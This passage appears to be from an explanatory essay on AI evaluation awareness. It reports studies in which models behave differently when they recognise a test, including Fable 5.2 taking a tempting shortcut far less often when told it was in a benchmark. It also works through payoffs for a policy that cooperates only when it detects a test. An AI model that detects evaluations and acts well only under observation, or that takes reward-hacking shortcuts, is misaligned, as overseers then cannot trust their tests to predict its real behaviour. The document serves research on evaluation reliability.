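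These rates can be used to estimate roughly how a policy would do if it one-boxed whenever it said it was in a test and two-boxed otherwise. Its cue for "real" would be the absence of such a statement, so h would be between 0.765 and 0.954, and f between 0.163 and 0.430. With the most favourable pair, h is less than six times f, and the policy averages about $838,000 in Newcomb's problem, well below the $1,000,000 for always one-boxing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the corresponding policy would earn about 3.5 with the most favourable pair and 2.5 with the least favourable, compared with 3 for always giving. Recognition at these rates could therefore already be an advantage when the payoffs are close together. However, the tests were not exact replays of real cases, and a simulation that reproduced the agent's observations exactly would offer fewer clues.

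All six models respected warnings less often in the tests than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so they did not use their awareness to look safer. A predictor that relied on these tests would have underestimated how often the models respect warnings. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts in which they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models' beliefs about what a test measured may explain the gap, though the tests only approximately matched the real cases.

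In another experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. If a predictor's simulations contained such a line and real runs did not, the predictor would forecast about a fifth as many shortcuts as Fable 5.2 actually took. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment.

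Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 were scored as showing internal signs of awareness connected to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A predictor would need that estimate to correct its forecasts.

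A simulation that deceives one model may not deceive its successor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that more capable models become better at noticing artificial data and inconsistent responses from tools. According to Infobae, even simulations that start from real conversations have this problem if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. Training can also make an agent better at detecting that a fixed environment is simulated, so a designer would need to measure h and f again as the policy improves.
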